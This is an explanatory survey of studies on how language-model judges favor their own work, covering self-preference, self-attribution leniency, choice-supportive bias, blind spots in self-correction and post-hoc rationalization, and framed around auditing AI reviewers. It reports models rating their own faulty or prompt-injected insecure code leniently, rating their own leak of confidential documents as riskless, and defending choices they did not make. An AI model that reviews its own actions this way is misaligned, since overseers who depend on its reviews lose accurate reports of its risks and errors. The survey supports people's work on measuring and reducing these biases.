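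*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study at Visa, found that hiding names helped somewhat more. Five models explained which kinds of merchants carry a high risk of fraud and refunds, then scored one another's explanations and their own out of 10. With names visible, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own work 0.77 points above the average from the other judges. With names hidden, the difference was 0.56. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored its own work 0.31 points below the others' average with names visible and 0.16 below with names hidden. Hiding names reduced the size of these differences by an average of 25.8%, but none of the five models switched from scoring itself above the others' average to below it, or the reverse.

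These scores also reflect how strict each judge was. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored GPT-5.1's work 0.33 points below the other judges' average, so it may have been a strict judge. When 26 payment experts scored the same explanations, GPT-5.1 gave its own work almost the same score as they did, while Gemini scored its own work 1.14 points higher than they did. The change in scores between the named and hidden conditions is better evidence of the effect of names, because a judge's general strictness should largely cancel out. But each model supplied only one set of explanations, so the result is based on only five sets.

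Removing names lets an auditor control what a model is told about who wrote a text, but the model could still favor its own work because of the style, structure or claims.

### The same judge, different wrong answers

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model that got a question wrong may also be unable to tell which of two answers is right. Such a model will sometimes pick its own wrong answer almost by guessing, and earlier studies counted those picks as self-preference.

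To find out how often this would happen anyway, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The better answer it competed against stayed the same. On open-ended tasks, "wrong" meant that neutral judges preferred the competing answer. Self-preference is whatever remains after subtracting this baseline:

excess = probability of picking its own wrong answer − probability of picking another model's wrong answer

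On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen 2.5 72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62.0%, compared with 42.7% for other models' wrong answers, a difference of 19.3 points. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average of 35.5%, only 0.3 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

Roytburg and colleagues applied this baseline to the methods of four earlier studies, including Panickssery's work on news summaries and *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which measured self-preference on open-ended tasks. They attribute an average of 89.6% of the self-preference in such tests to the judge's uncertainty on hard questions. Self-preference was significantly above the baseline in 28 of the 54 combinations of model and task, and at or below it in 21.

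The 89.6% matches a simple average over 50 of the combinations, leaving out the four with news summaries. Some combinations exceed 100% because the judge was less likely to pick its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers. Capping those at 100% would only lower the average to about 85%.

The average combines very different results for small and large models. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, the excess on MMLU rose with every increase in size, from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 19.3 for the 72B model. Llama 3.3 70B had an excess of 23.3 points, while Llama 3.2 3B was 12.6 points less likely to pick its own wrong answers than other models'. Most of the judges were small, and all were older than the ones that ranked the medical answers, so the 89.6% figure probably doesn't apply to current models.

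One wrong answer can be more convincing than another. GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to pick its own inferior news summaries than the inferior summaries that replaced them, but the replacements came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Their summaries may have been better than GPT-4's and still lost the comparison.

Roytburg and colleagues also tried a stricter match, in which the replacement had to reach the same wrong answer as the judge, so the two texts differed only in their reasoning. Averaged over tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, only three of the 11 judges still preferred their own version: Llama 3.3 70B by 13.5 points, Qwen 2.5 32B by 11.8 and Qwen 2.5 72B by 7.9. This suggests that larger models can favor their own reasoning even when the conclusion is identical. An audit that keeps only the cases where both models gave the same verdict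 makes a similar comparison.

### What the two designs leave open

Answer Rank Bias compares how different judges rank the same answer, but it doesn't control for differences in the judges' knowledge. Suppose a model's training has left it with the false information that a drug is safe during pregnancy. It will repeat the error in its answer and then rank that answer highly, while better-informed judges rank it lower. The measure counts this as self-preference, even though the model would have ranked another author's answer just as highly if it made the same claim.

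The matched wrong-answer baseline holds the judge and the question fixed, but the two wrong answers may differ in their errors or writing quality. It also covers only answers that lost the comparison, so it can't show whether a model overrates its good answers.

These differences help explain why all eight medical judges favored their own answers while most of the effect disappeared in Roytburg's tests. Answer Rank Bias includes the effect of a judge's mistaken beliefs, and the matched baseline removes some of that effect. The models and tasks also differed, so the two results don't contradict each other.

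An audit can combine both ideas by adding a third model that produced neither set of verdicts. In the invented example, the original model upheld its own verdicts 8 points more often than the foreign ones. If the third model upheld 78% of the original model's verdicts and 76% of the foreign ones, the original model's verdicts were 2 points easier to uphold, and 6 points of the gap remain unexplained. The third model can be stricter overall, because the auditor compares the gaps and not the rates. Keeping only the cases where the two sets have the same verdict then removes the original model's tendency to agree with its own conclusions.

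Ordinary variation between runs could explain some of the remaining gap. In *Identity-cued scoring asymmetry in LLM verification of realist CMO extraction*, Søfteland, Kvernebo and Bhatti-Søfteland (2026) had models check claims that other models had extracted from research, with cues about who had extracted them. After adjusting for strictness, the advantage for the checker's own family was smaller than the checker's retest variation in three of five families. But a bias smaller than the variation in a single score can still matter because, unlike that variation, it does not average out over many cases.

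### Why familiar text may score higher

A model might favor its own text because the text is easy for it to predict. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

If a model gives every token in a text a probability of 50%, the perplexity is 2, the same as for a choice between two equally likely tokens each time. At 25% per token, the perplexity is 4. Unlike entropy, perplexity depends on which tokens actually appear. A model's own text usually has a low perplexity for that model, since the model generated it by selecting tokens to which it gave a high probability.

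Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed perplexity as the cause of self-preference. They used pairs of chatbot answers that people had voted on. When people preferred GPT-4's answer to a rival's, GPT-4's judgment matched theirs 94.5% of the time, compared with only 42.5% when people preferred the rival's answer. But people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, so the exceptions probably included many close calls, a problem that Roytburg's baseline addresses.

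Wataoka and colleagues examined six open-weight models whose token probabilities they could read. Four of them favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, and the effect was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. If this finding is right, a judge can favor its own work without recognizing it. But the researchers could not calculate perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest bias, so they could not test whether perplexity explains its bias.

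Awuni and colleagues found a similar pattern between model families. Their judges' average perplexity (lower means more predictable) was about 2 on text from their own family and about 4 on text from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the family preference by 61%, though the researchers don't claim that the difference causes the preference. A text is more predictable partly because a related model wrote it, so the adjustment would remove some of the family preference even if predictability didn't cause it. A model may also find a statement more predictable because it agrees with the statement.

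In the story-element experiment by Chae and colleagues, every model chose from the same prewritten sentences, which removed differences in wording. Without author labels, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models' selections on a scale of 1 to 7, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. These gaps mostly reflected differences in the quality of the selections. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for quality and the judges' strictness and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

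Chae and colleagues see this as evidence against the familiarity explanation. The models' selections were distinctive enough for a simple classifier to identify the model behind one 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Each model's own selections should therefore have been the most familiar to it. But the sentences were the same for every model and appeared in random order, so a model's own selection may not have been any easier to predict token by token. The result is equally consistent with self-preference depending on wording.

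### Rewording as a disguise

If a model recognizes its own work by the wording, an auditor could change the wording. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) tried this with multiple-choice questions about long reading passages. Each model chose an option and gave a short reason, then, acting as judge, compared its answer with another model's. The researchers focused on cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the other was right. They had a separate model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. The table shows the results for four of the nine judges tested.

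| Judge | Picked the right answer, original text | Picked the right answer, two words replaced | Recognized its own answer, original text | Recognized its own answer, two words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

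All four judges improved, but three of them still chose their own wrong answer about two-thirds of the time. Changing the words did not seem to make the answers worse. Human raters saw no difference in quality across 500 examples, and judges that had written neither answer reacted less to the new words than the author did.

Mahbub and Feng conclude that the judges favored their own answers less because they recognized them less. The table only modestly supports that explanation, since Mistral Small improved the most even though it had rarely recognized its own answers. A preference for familiar text could produce the same result, because replacing a word that a model chose makes the text less predictable to that model in particular.

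The researchers then had each judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. They expected self-preference to fall again, but the judges recognized their own answers more often and were more likely to choose them when those answers were wrong. Mahbub and Feng argue that, without differences in style, the judges chose the answer they agreed with. The paraphrases may also have weakened the correct answers, since the human quality check covered only the synonyms.

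Style still affected the judge's choice when it conflicted with agreement. In another test, the judge and the other model wrote the reasons for each other's options. The three stronger models became more likely to choose the other model's correct option when they had written the reason for it.

Rewording cannot hide a belief that the author and the reviewer share, because removing the belief would change what the verdict says. Even light rewording can change a verdict's meaning. In a medical or legal verdict, replacing "may" with "could" is probably harmless, but replacing "negligent" with "careless" might not be. If rewording introduces errors into 3 of every 100 verdicts and the reviewer correctly rejects those, the uphold rate falls by 3 points with no change in favoritism.

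Code is easier to disguise than written reasons because a script can check whether a rewritten program still works, and written reasons have no equivalent test. Mahbub and Feng had a model rewrite programs in a different style and discarded the 2% whose output changed. After the rewriting, Llama 3.3 70B was more likely to choose a competitor's correct program over its own faulty one for five of the six competing models. When the competitor was GPT-3.5 Turbo, its success rate rose from 23% to 55%.

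A successful disguise can also make a judge less accurate. Replacing two words helped DeepSeek-V3 reject its own wrong answers, but its overall accuracy fell by 2.8%, so it must also have rejected more of its own correct ones. That loss is acceptable in an audit meant to measure favoritism, but it may not be for a company that wants the most accurate review.

An auditor who uses rewording should reword both the model's own verdicts and those of others, and should also run the review on the original texts. The rewording model should come from a different family than the reviewer, or it may replace one familiar style with another. When Chae and colleagues repeated their experiment with research proposals, they used Claude Haiku 4.5 to even out the style, although one of the judges, Claude Opus 4.7, belonged to the same family. A third model can review both versions to show whether rewording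 changed the quality. If rewording shrinks the gap between the two sets of verdicts for the reviewer but not for the third model, wording was probably part of the cause.

The auditor can avoid rewording by showing the reviewer only the verdict. If both models approved an application, the reviewer sees the same text whichever model made the decision, so the hidden author can't influence the review. But the reviewer can no longer catch a bad argument for a correct verdict, which is often the purpose of oversight. Verdict-only reviews are still useful as a control. When the two models' verdicts are identical, any difference between how often the reviewer upholds its own decisions and the other model's must be sampling noise, so it gives a rough idea of how large a gap chance alone can produce.

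## How a verdict changes when the decision is presented as the model's own

Models tend to judge the same verdict differently when its apparent author changes. They are more likely to stick with an answer when they can see that they gave it, which in people is called choice-supportive bias. They also tend to judge work more favorably when it appears to be their own, which is called self-attribution bias. The size of both effects depends heavily on how the experimenter indicates the author.

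### A second chance to answer

Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B 2,000 questions, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. After Gemma answered, they asked again, added advice from a fictional second model, and let Gemma change its answer. They told Gemma that the second model agreed, that it disagreed, or that its answer was hidden. They also gave the second model a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. In half of the runs, Gemma could see its first answer in its own earlier turn, and in the other half "xx" replaced that answer.

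Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. These are averages over the three kinds of advice:

| Advice from the second model | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| None | About 12% | 0% |
| Agrees | Close to 0% | 0% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

The 12% is calculated from the other rates in its column. About four-fifths of the gap between the two averages comes from cases where the advice disagreed with Gemma's answer, so those averages mostly show how well Gemma resisted contradiction. The middle row is a better guide to an audit, because an audit gives the reviewer no advice. In that row, seeing its own answer cut Gemma's changes from about 12% to none.

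Hiding the answer gives the right baseline because it shows how often Gemma would have changed its answer anyway. With the same question, layout and invitation to change, Gemma still switched about 12% of the time when its answer was hidden, because of random sampling and small differences in the prompt. This rules out the explanation that the rate was 0% for visible answers simply because Gemma was sure of them. A new conversation containing only the question would be a worse comparison, since it would also remove the invitation and the text about the second model.

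With no advice, Gemma's confidence in its answer was 21 percentage points too high on average when the answer was visible, compared with 0.1 points when it was hidden. Seeing the answer should not have made Gemma more confident, because the answer was a single letter that the same weights had produced from the same question and so contained no new information.

The researchers calculated this confidence from token probabilities instead of asking Gemma how sure it was. Kumaran (2026) found in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that the confidence a model states mainly reflects its readiness to commit to an answer, and that token probabilities were a better guide to whether the answer was right.

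Sticking with a visible answer also had a benefit, because Gemma overreacted to disagreement. Suppose it is 80% sure of an answer, and a model that is right 70% of the time disagrees. Its confidence should fall to 63%:

0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell 2.58 times as far as it should have. In this example, it would fall to about 37%, and Gemma would switch answers. When the first answer was visible, the two errors largely canceled out. After contrary advice, Gemma's confidence was then 9 points too high on average, compared with 30 points too low when the answer was hidden.

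Kumaran and colleagues also tested other explanations for the bias. On an easy task, picking the even number out of two, they replaced Gemma's answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answer, so it was not just copying what it saw. The bias also persisted with made-up cities whose latitudes were all in the prompt, so it was not caused by text in the prompt outweighing what a model remembers from training.

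Finally, Gemma was told that the first answer came from a different model of similar size. It then changed the answer 33.2% of the time when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, so seeing the answer no longer made Gemma more likely to keep it. A careful reasoner would do the reverse, because another model's answer is at least some evidence about the right answer, while Gemma's own answer gave it no new information.

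Other models besides Gemma show the effect. Without advice, GPT-4o changed 35.2% of its hidden answers but only 0.7% of its visible ones. When the advice disagreed with its answer, GPT-4o changed 83.8% of visible answers, almost as many as hidden ones (87.9%). OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, changed 18.1% of visible answers and 42.6% of hidden ones on average. *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (2025) reports similar tendencies in tests of 19 models, using tasks adapted from research on people.

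### Rating code in the model's own turn

Khullar and colleagues studied longer pieces of work, asking ten models, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, to rate code patches (proposed changes to a program) and actions on a computer. In the baseline, the patch appeared in a user turn in a fresh context. In the "previous turn" format, the same patch appeared in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single response.

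Some of the patches were attempts to fix real software bugs, and each project's tests showed whether a patch worked. The researchers could therefore measure how well the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones. They used the AUROC, which here is the chance that a working patch gets a higher rating than a faulty one, with ties counting as half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing.

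Suppose three working patches get ratings of 9, 8 and 6, and two faulty ones get 7 and 3. Of the six possible pairs of a working patch and a faulty one, the working patch is rated higher in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Adding a point to every rating doesn't change the AUROC, because the order stays the same. But if the reviewer becomes lenient only toward the lowest-rated patch and raises its 3 to a 7, the working patch is rated higher in only four of the six pairs, and the AUROC falls to 0.67.

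The AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 when the patch was in an earlier assistant turn, and 0.89 when the model rated the patch in the same response. This means that the share of pairs of one working and one faulty patch that the model ranked in the wrong order rose from about 1% to 8% and 11%. The ratings must have risen more for faulty patches than for working ones, because an equal rise for all patches would not have changed the AUROC. The plotted ratings show the same pattern.

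The paper is inconsistent about which model produced these figures. According to the plot's caption, GPT-5 rated its own code, and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code for comparison. In the main text, Claude Sonnet 4 is the reviewer throughout. The caption is more plausible because it explains why the plot includes two models. If it is right, 0.99, 0.92 and 0.89 are GPT-5's results. The drop doesn't depend on which version is right, since all three figures describe a model rating its own patches.

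Another test used patches with known security flaws. Khullar and colleagues used prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material that a model will read. They added code comments that seemed to come from the project's maintainers and requested unsafe practices, such as building database commands in a way that attackers can exploit. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed these requests, then asked the same model whether to approve them. In one setting, approval was five times as likely as in the baseline when the patch appeared to be the model's own. Any tendency of the model to miss these flaws as a reviewer can't explain the increase, because it would affect the baseline too.

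Some of the largest changes came from a simulation in which an AI assistant could leak confidential documents by email. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context and 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Equally large changes in the other direction were 5 to 10 times rarer. In the computer-use tests, the researchers left out cases where a model refused to accept that it had taken a harmful action. This could make models look more lenient than they are, because the model may have objected most strongly in those cases.

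Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated insecure code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. They tested this in detail only on that model.

### Other models' work in the same position

To test whether the conversation format alone made the models lenient, Khullar and colleagues had them rate one another's patches as well as their own. Ratings rose most when a model was rating its own patch, and often barely changed for another model's patch. The researchers conclude that the full effect requires a model to recognize its own work in some way.

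This is less certain because the methods section and appendix differ on the setup. In the methods section, another model's patch is placed in the assistant turn as if the reviewer had written it, but according to the appendix, the researchers told the reviewer that a different model had produced it. If they did, that statement might have removed the bias, as it did for Gemma, without any need for recognition. Part of the difference in AUROC could also come from a difference between reviewers. The AUROC for other models' patches stayed at 0.99 in every format, but if the caption is right, those ratings came from Claude Sonnet 4, and the ratings behind the lower AUROCs came from GPT-5.

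The bias was sometimes still noticeable when none of the models had written the material, as in a set of 200 computer-use scenarios. In a test with fixed essays on ethical questions, the direction of the bias is unclear. The main text reports that models more often rated an essay as less harmful when it appeared to be their own, but the table of results labels seven of the ten models as harsher on themselves. The label may have the sign reversed, since a negative change in a harm rating means more leniency.

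A fresh session made little difference in *Cross-Context Review*, perhaps partly because the reviewer was looking for someone else's mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the documents and code, but Song then planted five errors in each. Khullar's results would predict a weaker bias in this case.

### When a stated author matters

The results of the two main experiments seem to conflict on whether the stated author affects a verdict. Kumaran and colleagues removed the bias in Gemma by naming another model as the author, but in Khullar and colleagues' study, stating who wrote a patch made little difference. The location of the text may explain this, because Kumaran and colleagues changed the stated author of an answer that stayed in the assistant turn, while Khullar and colleagues did so only for patches in the user turn.

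| Where the content was | Stated author: the model itself | No stated author | Stated author: another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant turn | Sticks with its answer (Kumaran and colleagues) | More lenient (Khullar and colleagues) | No bias (Kumaran and colleagues) |
| User turn | Close to the baseline (Khullar and colleagues) | Baseline (Khullar and colleagues) | Close to the baseline (Khullar and colleagues) |

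Together, the results suggest that a model treats text in its own turn as its own unless told otherwise, while telling it that it wrote text shown in the user turn does little to make it treat that text as its own.

This explanation fits the results but is not well tested. The studies used different tasks and measures, and Gemma chose between two answers while Khullar's models gave ratings. When Kumaran and colleagues attributed the answer to another model, they also told Gemma that this model's accuracy was unknown. They gave no such warning about Gemma's own answer, and the warning alone might have made Gemma more willing to switch.

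Stated labels can also matter more than Khullar's results suggest. Chae and colleagues, using newer models, found that a label alone changed the scores for selections of story elements. In Khullar's study, "close to the baseline" means that a model's average ratings under different labels typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. A difference of that size could still change verdicts near an approval threshold.

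*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that six open-weight models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's reduced its overconfidence. Sycophancy can't explain this, since it would make the models more confident in the user's answers.

An audit can separate position from label by crossing them. In the invented example of 400 applications, the model upheld 92% of its verdicts under the "own" label and 80% under the "other" label. Suppose the auditor had also placed the "own" verdicts in an assistant turn and the "other" verdicts in a user turn. Two more sets of reviews would complete the comparison:

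| Share upheld | "Other" label | "Own" label |
|---|---|---|
| User turn | 80% | 82% |
| Assistant turn | 81% | 92% |

With these numbers, an auditor who changed only the label would find an effect of 2 points in the user turn and 11 in the assistant turn. Changing only the position would have an effect of 1 point under the "other" label and 10 under the "own" label. Neither cue has much effect alone, and the 12-point difference depends on the two together. An auditor who tested only the first and last cells would find that difference but couldn't tell that it depends on both cues.

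### Errors that a model leaves standing

A model may also fail to correct an error in its own turn that it would correct in a user's message. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) calls this the self-correction blind spot. The simplest example is the question "What is 1 + 1?" with the answer 3. A model pointed out the mistake when the wrong answer was in the user's message, but ended its turn without correcting it when the answer was at the start of its own response.

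Tsui measured how often a model reached the right answer despite the planted error and compared the two positions:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the assistant turn / accuracy with the error in the user turn)

A small DeepSeek model recovered from 90.6% of very simple errors when they appeared in the user turn, but only 46.2% when they appeared in its own. This relative drop of 49% is called the model's blind spot. The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open-weight models without extended reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. The errors ranged from trivial slips to faulty steps in real mathematical solutions.

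The comparison rules out ignorance as the main cause, because the same model could correct the same error elsewhere. But moving the error from the user turn to the model's own turn also changed the task from responding to a message to continuing a response that might already look finished, with no request to check anything. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who seems to have written the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

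Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. This suggests that the models could have found most of the errors but did not check for them. Training data may explain this. In several standard training sets, the typical example contains no words like "Wait" or "However" that often introduce a correction. In two sets produced by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. When Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of those sets, its blind spot shrank by 76.0%.

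Tsui also found a trace of the effect inside two small models by taking the average difference in their activations between the two positions. Subtracting this difference while a model processed an error in its own turn made corrections more common, although the text was unchanged. A random change of the same size generally had little effect. "Wait" barely moved the activations along the direction of this difference, so it probably works in another way.

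Reasoning models had little or no blind spot in Tsui's test, which seems to conflict with Khullar's finding that extra reasoning did not reduce self-attribution bias. The two tests probably measure different failures. Tsui's models had to decide on their own to check an answer, which reasoning models do habitually. Khullar's models were always asked to check the work, and were too lenient when they did. Models in an audit are also always asked to review, so the results should depend more on how lenient they are than on whether they start checking.

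The 64.5% also comes from planted errors. To test real ones, Tsui showed models errors they had made and left uncorrected, presented as a user's work. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower limit on the errors that a model could have caught in its own work, but even these figures may be partly due to chance. Every answer in the test was wrong, so a random change could only help. Presenting some of the models' correct answers in the same way would show how many they reject by mistake.

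### Leniency after an earlier audit

Earlier work in a conversation can affect a model's review of a different case. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) tested three open-weight models on mathematics solutions that human experts had marked as correct, so any error a model reported was a false alarm. In some runs, the model had checked and repaired a solution to another problem earlier in the conversation. In others, the conversation contained an unrelated exchange of similar length.

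The earlier audit reduced false alarms for all three models under all five wordings of the instructions, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with the unrelated exchange. A reviewer that reports fewer errors may be more accurate or just more lenient, so the researchers also tested solutions with known errors. They then used two measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

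c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a distance from 50% on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the reviewer is better at telling faulty solutions from correct ones. A higher c means the reviewer needs more evidence before reporting an error.

Without any earlier exchange, Ministral 3 14B reported errors in 96.9% of the faulty solutions and 69.1% of the correct ones. After an audit and repair in its own turn, those rates fell to 95.7% and 62.6%. Calculated from these rates, d′ (sensitivity) hardly changed, going from 1.37 to 1.40, while c (response bias) rose from −1.18 to −1.02. The model had become more lenient without clearly becoming better at spotting errors. In Khullar's code reviews, by contrast, AUROC fell, which means the reviewers became worse at separating good work from bad.

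The leniency helped here because Ministral had been far too strict. One of the researchers examined 50 of its false alarms and judged 41 to be simply wrong. When the two Qwen models could reason first, they raised far fewer false alarms to begin with. An earlier audit still cut that number by about a fifth but no longer improved their overall accuracy.

This effect depends little on who appears to have done the earlier audit. Mazaheri and Mazaheri placed that audit in an assistant turn or a user turn and labeled it as the model's own work or another model's. For the two Qwen models, false-alarm rates differed by less than one percentage point across the four versions. Ministral unexpectedly raised more false alarms when the audit was in an assistant turn. The solution under review never appeared to be the model's own, so these results don't contradict Khullar's.

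The model was also not simply continuing in the same tone. If it had been, it should have reported more errors after an earlier audit that found one. For Ministral, such an audit led to even fewer false alarms than an ordinary one. Results for the other models were unclear.

The effect may not extend to all models. The researchers excluded two Gemma models because instructions to be strict or lenient hardly affected their false-alarm rates. One of these models raised slightly more false alarms, rather than fewer, after an earlier audit.

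Reviewing the same work twice in one conversation can also make a reviewer more critical. In Song's experiment, a second review in the session that had produced the work had an F1 of 21.7%, compared with 28.6% for a review in a fresh session. Only 21.0% of the problems it reported were real, down from 26.2% for a single review in the original session. The language of the reviews also differed, which may explain the difference from the fresh session. *When Does a Second Model Help?* describes a related test in which a second round of review increased false alarms by 62%.

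An earlier review can make the model more or less likely to uphold the next decision. If an auditor runs all 400 re-reviews in one conversation, the uphold rate may drift, and the drift could look like an effect of the label if most of the "own" reviews come later. Starting each review in a fresh context prevents earlier reviews from influencing later ones.

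## How models explain decisions after the fact

A model that reviews a verdict usually gives reasons for its answer. These reasons may describe what led to the answer, or they may be rationalizations, meaning reasons that fit the answer but did not produce it.

An auditor can test for rationalization by keeping the case the same and switching the verdict. Suppose a model approved an application because of the applicant's steady income. The auditor tells the model that it rejected the application and asks why. If the model lists the applicant's weaknesses just as confidently, its reasons depend on the verdict it was given, so the original reasons are weak evidence of how it decided. This doesn't prove that the model made them up.

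A model that goes along with a false account of its decision may have honestly changed its mind. It may have read the case again and concluded that rejection is right, as it did in 16% of the re-decisions in the invented example of 400 applications. It may also be deferring to the user because it tends to avoid contradicting people. A fair test therefore needs a re-decision rate for comparison and wording that doesn't pressure the model.

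### People who defend a choice they did not make

Psychologists first ran this kind of test on people. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice.

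People noticed the switch immediately in only 46 of 354 trials (13%). Counting switches they mentioned only later, they noticed at most 26%. Switches between very different faces were no easier to notice than switches between similar ones. The researchers called this failure "choice blindness", and Trouche and colleagues later adapted the method for their logic problems.

Independent raters found that people explained the switched choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some people mentioned a feature that only the switched face had, which could not have been the reason for their original choice. Others described the face they had actually chosen, for example praising a woman's smile when the woman in the photograph they were holding looked solemn.

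Politeness doesn't seem to explain the result. According to Johansson, as reported in *The Psychologist*, interviews afterwards showed that participants had not simply been afraid to speak up. Forgetting is not a full explanation either. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014), 88 people rated faces and then saw their ratings, some of which the researchers had changed by three points on a ten-point scale. People missed about 41% of these changes. But when the researchers told them that some ratings had been changed and asked for the originals, they gave the altered rating in only 3% of trials.

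In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the experiment with a task that AI companies use to train models. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and picked the better one. Four times per person, the next page presented the rejected answer as the one they had picked, and they had to justify the choice. In 91% of the 200 switched trials, they did not object.

But the justifications show that much less than 91% was clear rationalization:

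| What the justification contained | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9% |
| Details from the answer the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Details from the switched answer | 42 | 21% |
| Only general praise | 71 | 35.5% |

More people described the answer they had chosen than the one on the screen. Nine participants who had not objected to any of their four switches later described the trick in a questionnaire. The 91% therefore combines people who believed the page, people who ignored it, and people who noticed the switch but didn't object. Language models sorted the justifications into these categories, though Wu reports that people checked the results.

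### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

Wu then tested 15 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on 200 pairs of answers. Each model chose an answer and explained why. The next message named the wrong answer ("Great, so you preferred Response A" when the model had chosen B, or the reverse) and asked the model to elaborate. Nine of the models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%.

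In one pilot example, DeepSeek-V3 first chose answer B because it steered the conversation toward a solution, and called A unhelpful and repetitive. When the model was told that it had preferred A, it praised A as focused and clear and said that B introduced a confusing tangent. This fits the definition of rationalization, but the model may also have been deferring to the user.

These rates can't be compared directly with the 91% for people. The people saw only the switched answer and had to rely on memory, while the models' original choices and reasons were still in the conversation. Anyone reading the conversation could also have spotted the false statement, so a correction doesn't show that a model has knowledge of itself beyond what the text says.

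To find out what the models relied on, Wu removed the reasons from the first turn and left only the letter of the chosen answer. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also accepted the false statement significantly more often, one accepted it less often, and six still almost always rejected it. Wu concludes that models detect the switch by matching text, not by monitoring themselves. The result shows that the earlier reasons mattered for DeepSeek-R1, but a model could still reject the statement just by reading the letter in the first turn.

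Accepting the statement would not have proved a lack of self-knowledge either, because a model may have detected the contradiction and gone along with the user anyway. Models readily went along with the user in Wu's third condition, in which the user correctly named the model's choice, said the other answer was much better, and asked the model to reconsider. The median acceptance rate was 91.4% across 13 models, excluding two for which a coding error had combined the pressure with a false statement.

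That figure measures deference, because nobody misled the models about what they had chosen. Some of the reversals may have been reasonable. The pairs came from a dataset on which the human participants agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time, so many of the choices were probably close.

Wu also reports that models accepted the false statement more often when their original preference was weak. But the study counted a preference as weak if it differed from the dataset's human label, which is not the same as the model being unsure. A better measure would be how often the model makes the same choice when it decides again.

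### Words placed in a model's mouth

In a test of self-knowledge, the model must not be able to infer the answer from the text alone. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic created such a test by changing a model's activations without changing the text.

Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in their answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". Lindsey then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. The models usually said it was an accident. They could have worked this out from the text, because the word had nothing to do with the sentence.

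In other runs, Lindsey added a pattern representing the concept of bread to the model's activations while it was reading the sentence. Lindsey obtained this pattern by recording the activations after a request to talk about bread and subtracting the average for other words. With the pattern added, Claude Opus 4.1 was more likely to say that it had meant to say "bread", even though the conversation up to that point was identical.

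Two controls support the idea that the model checks the word against its earlier activations. Adding the concept of a different word did not have the same effect, so the effect was not just a reaction to any disturbance. Adding the right concept after the word "bread" appeared did not work either, so the concept had to be present beforehand. This goes further than Wu's experiment because someone reading only the conversation could not tell the two kinds of run apart.

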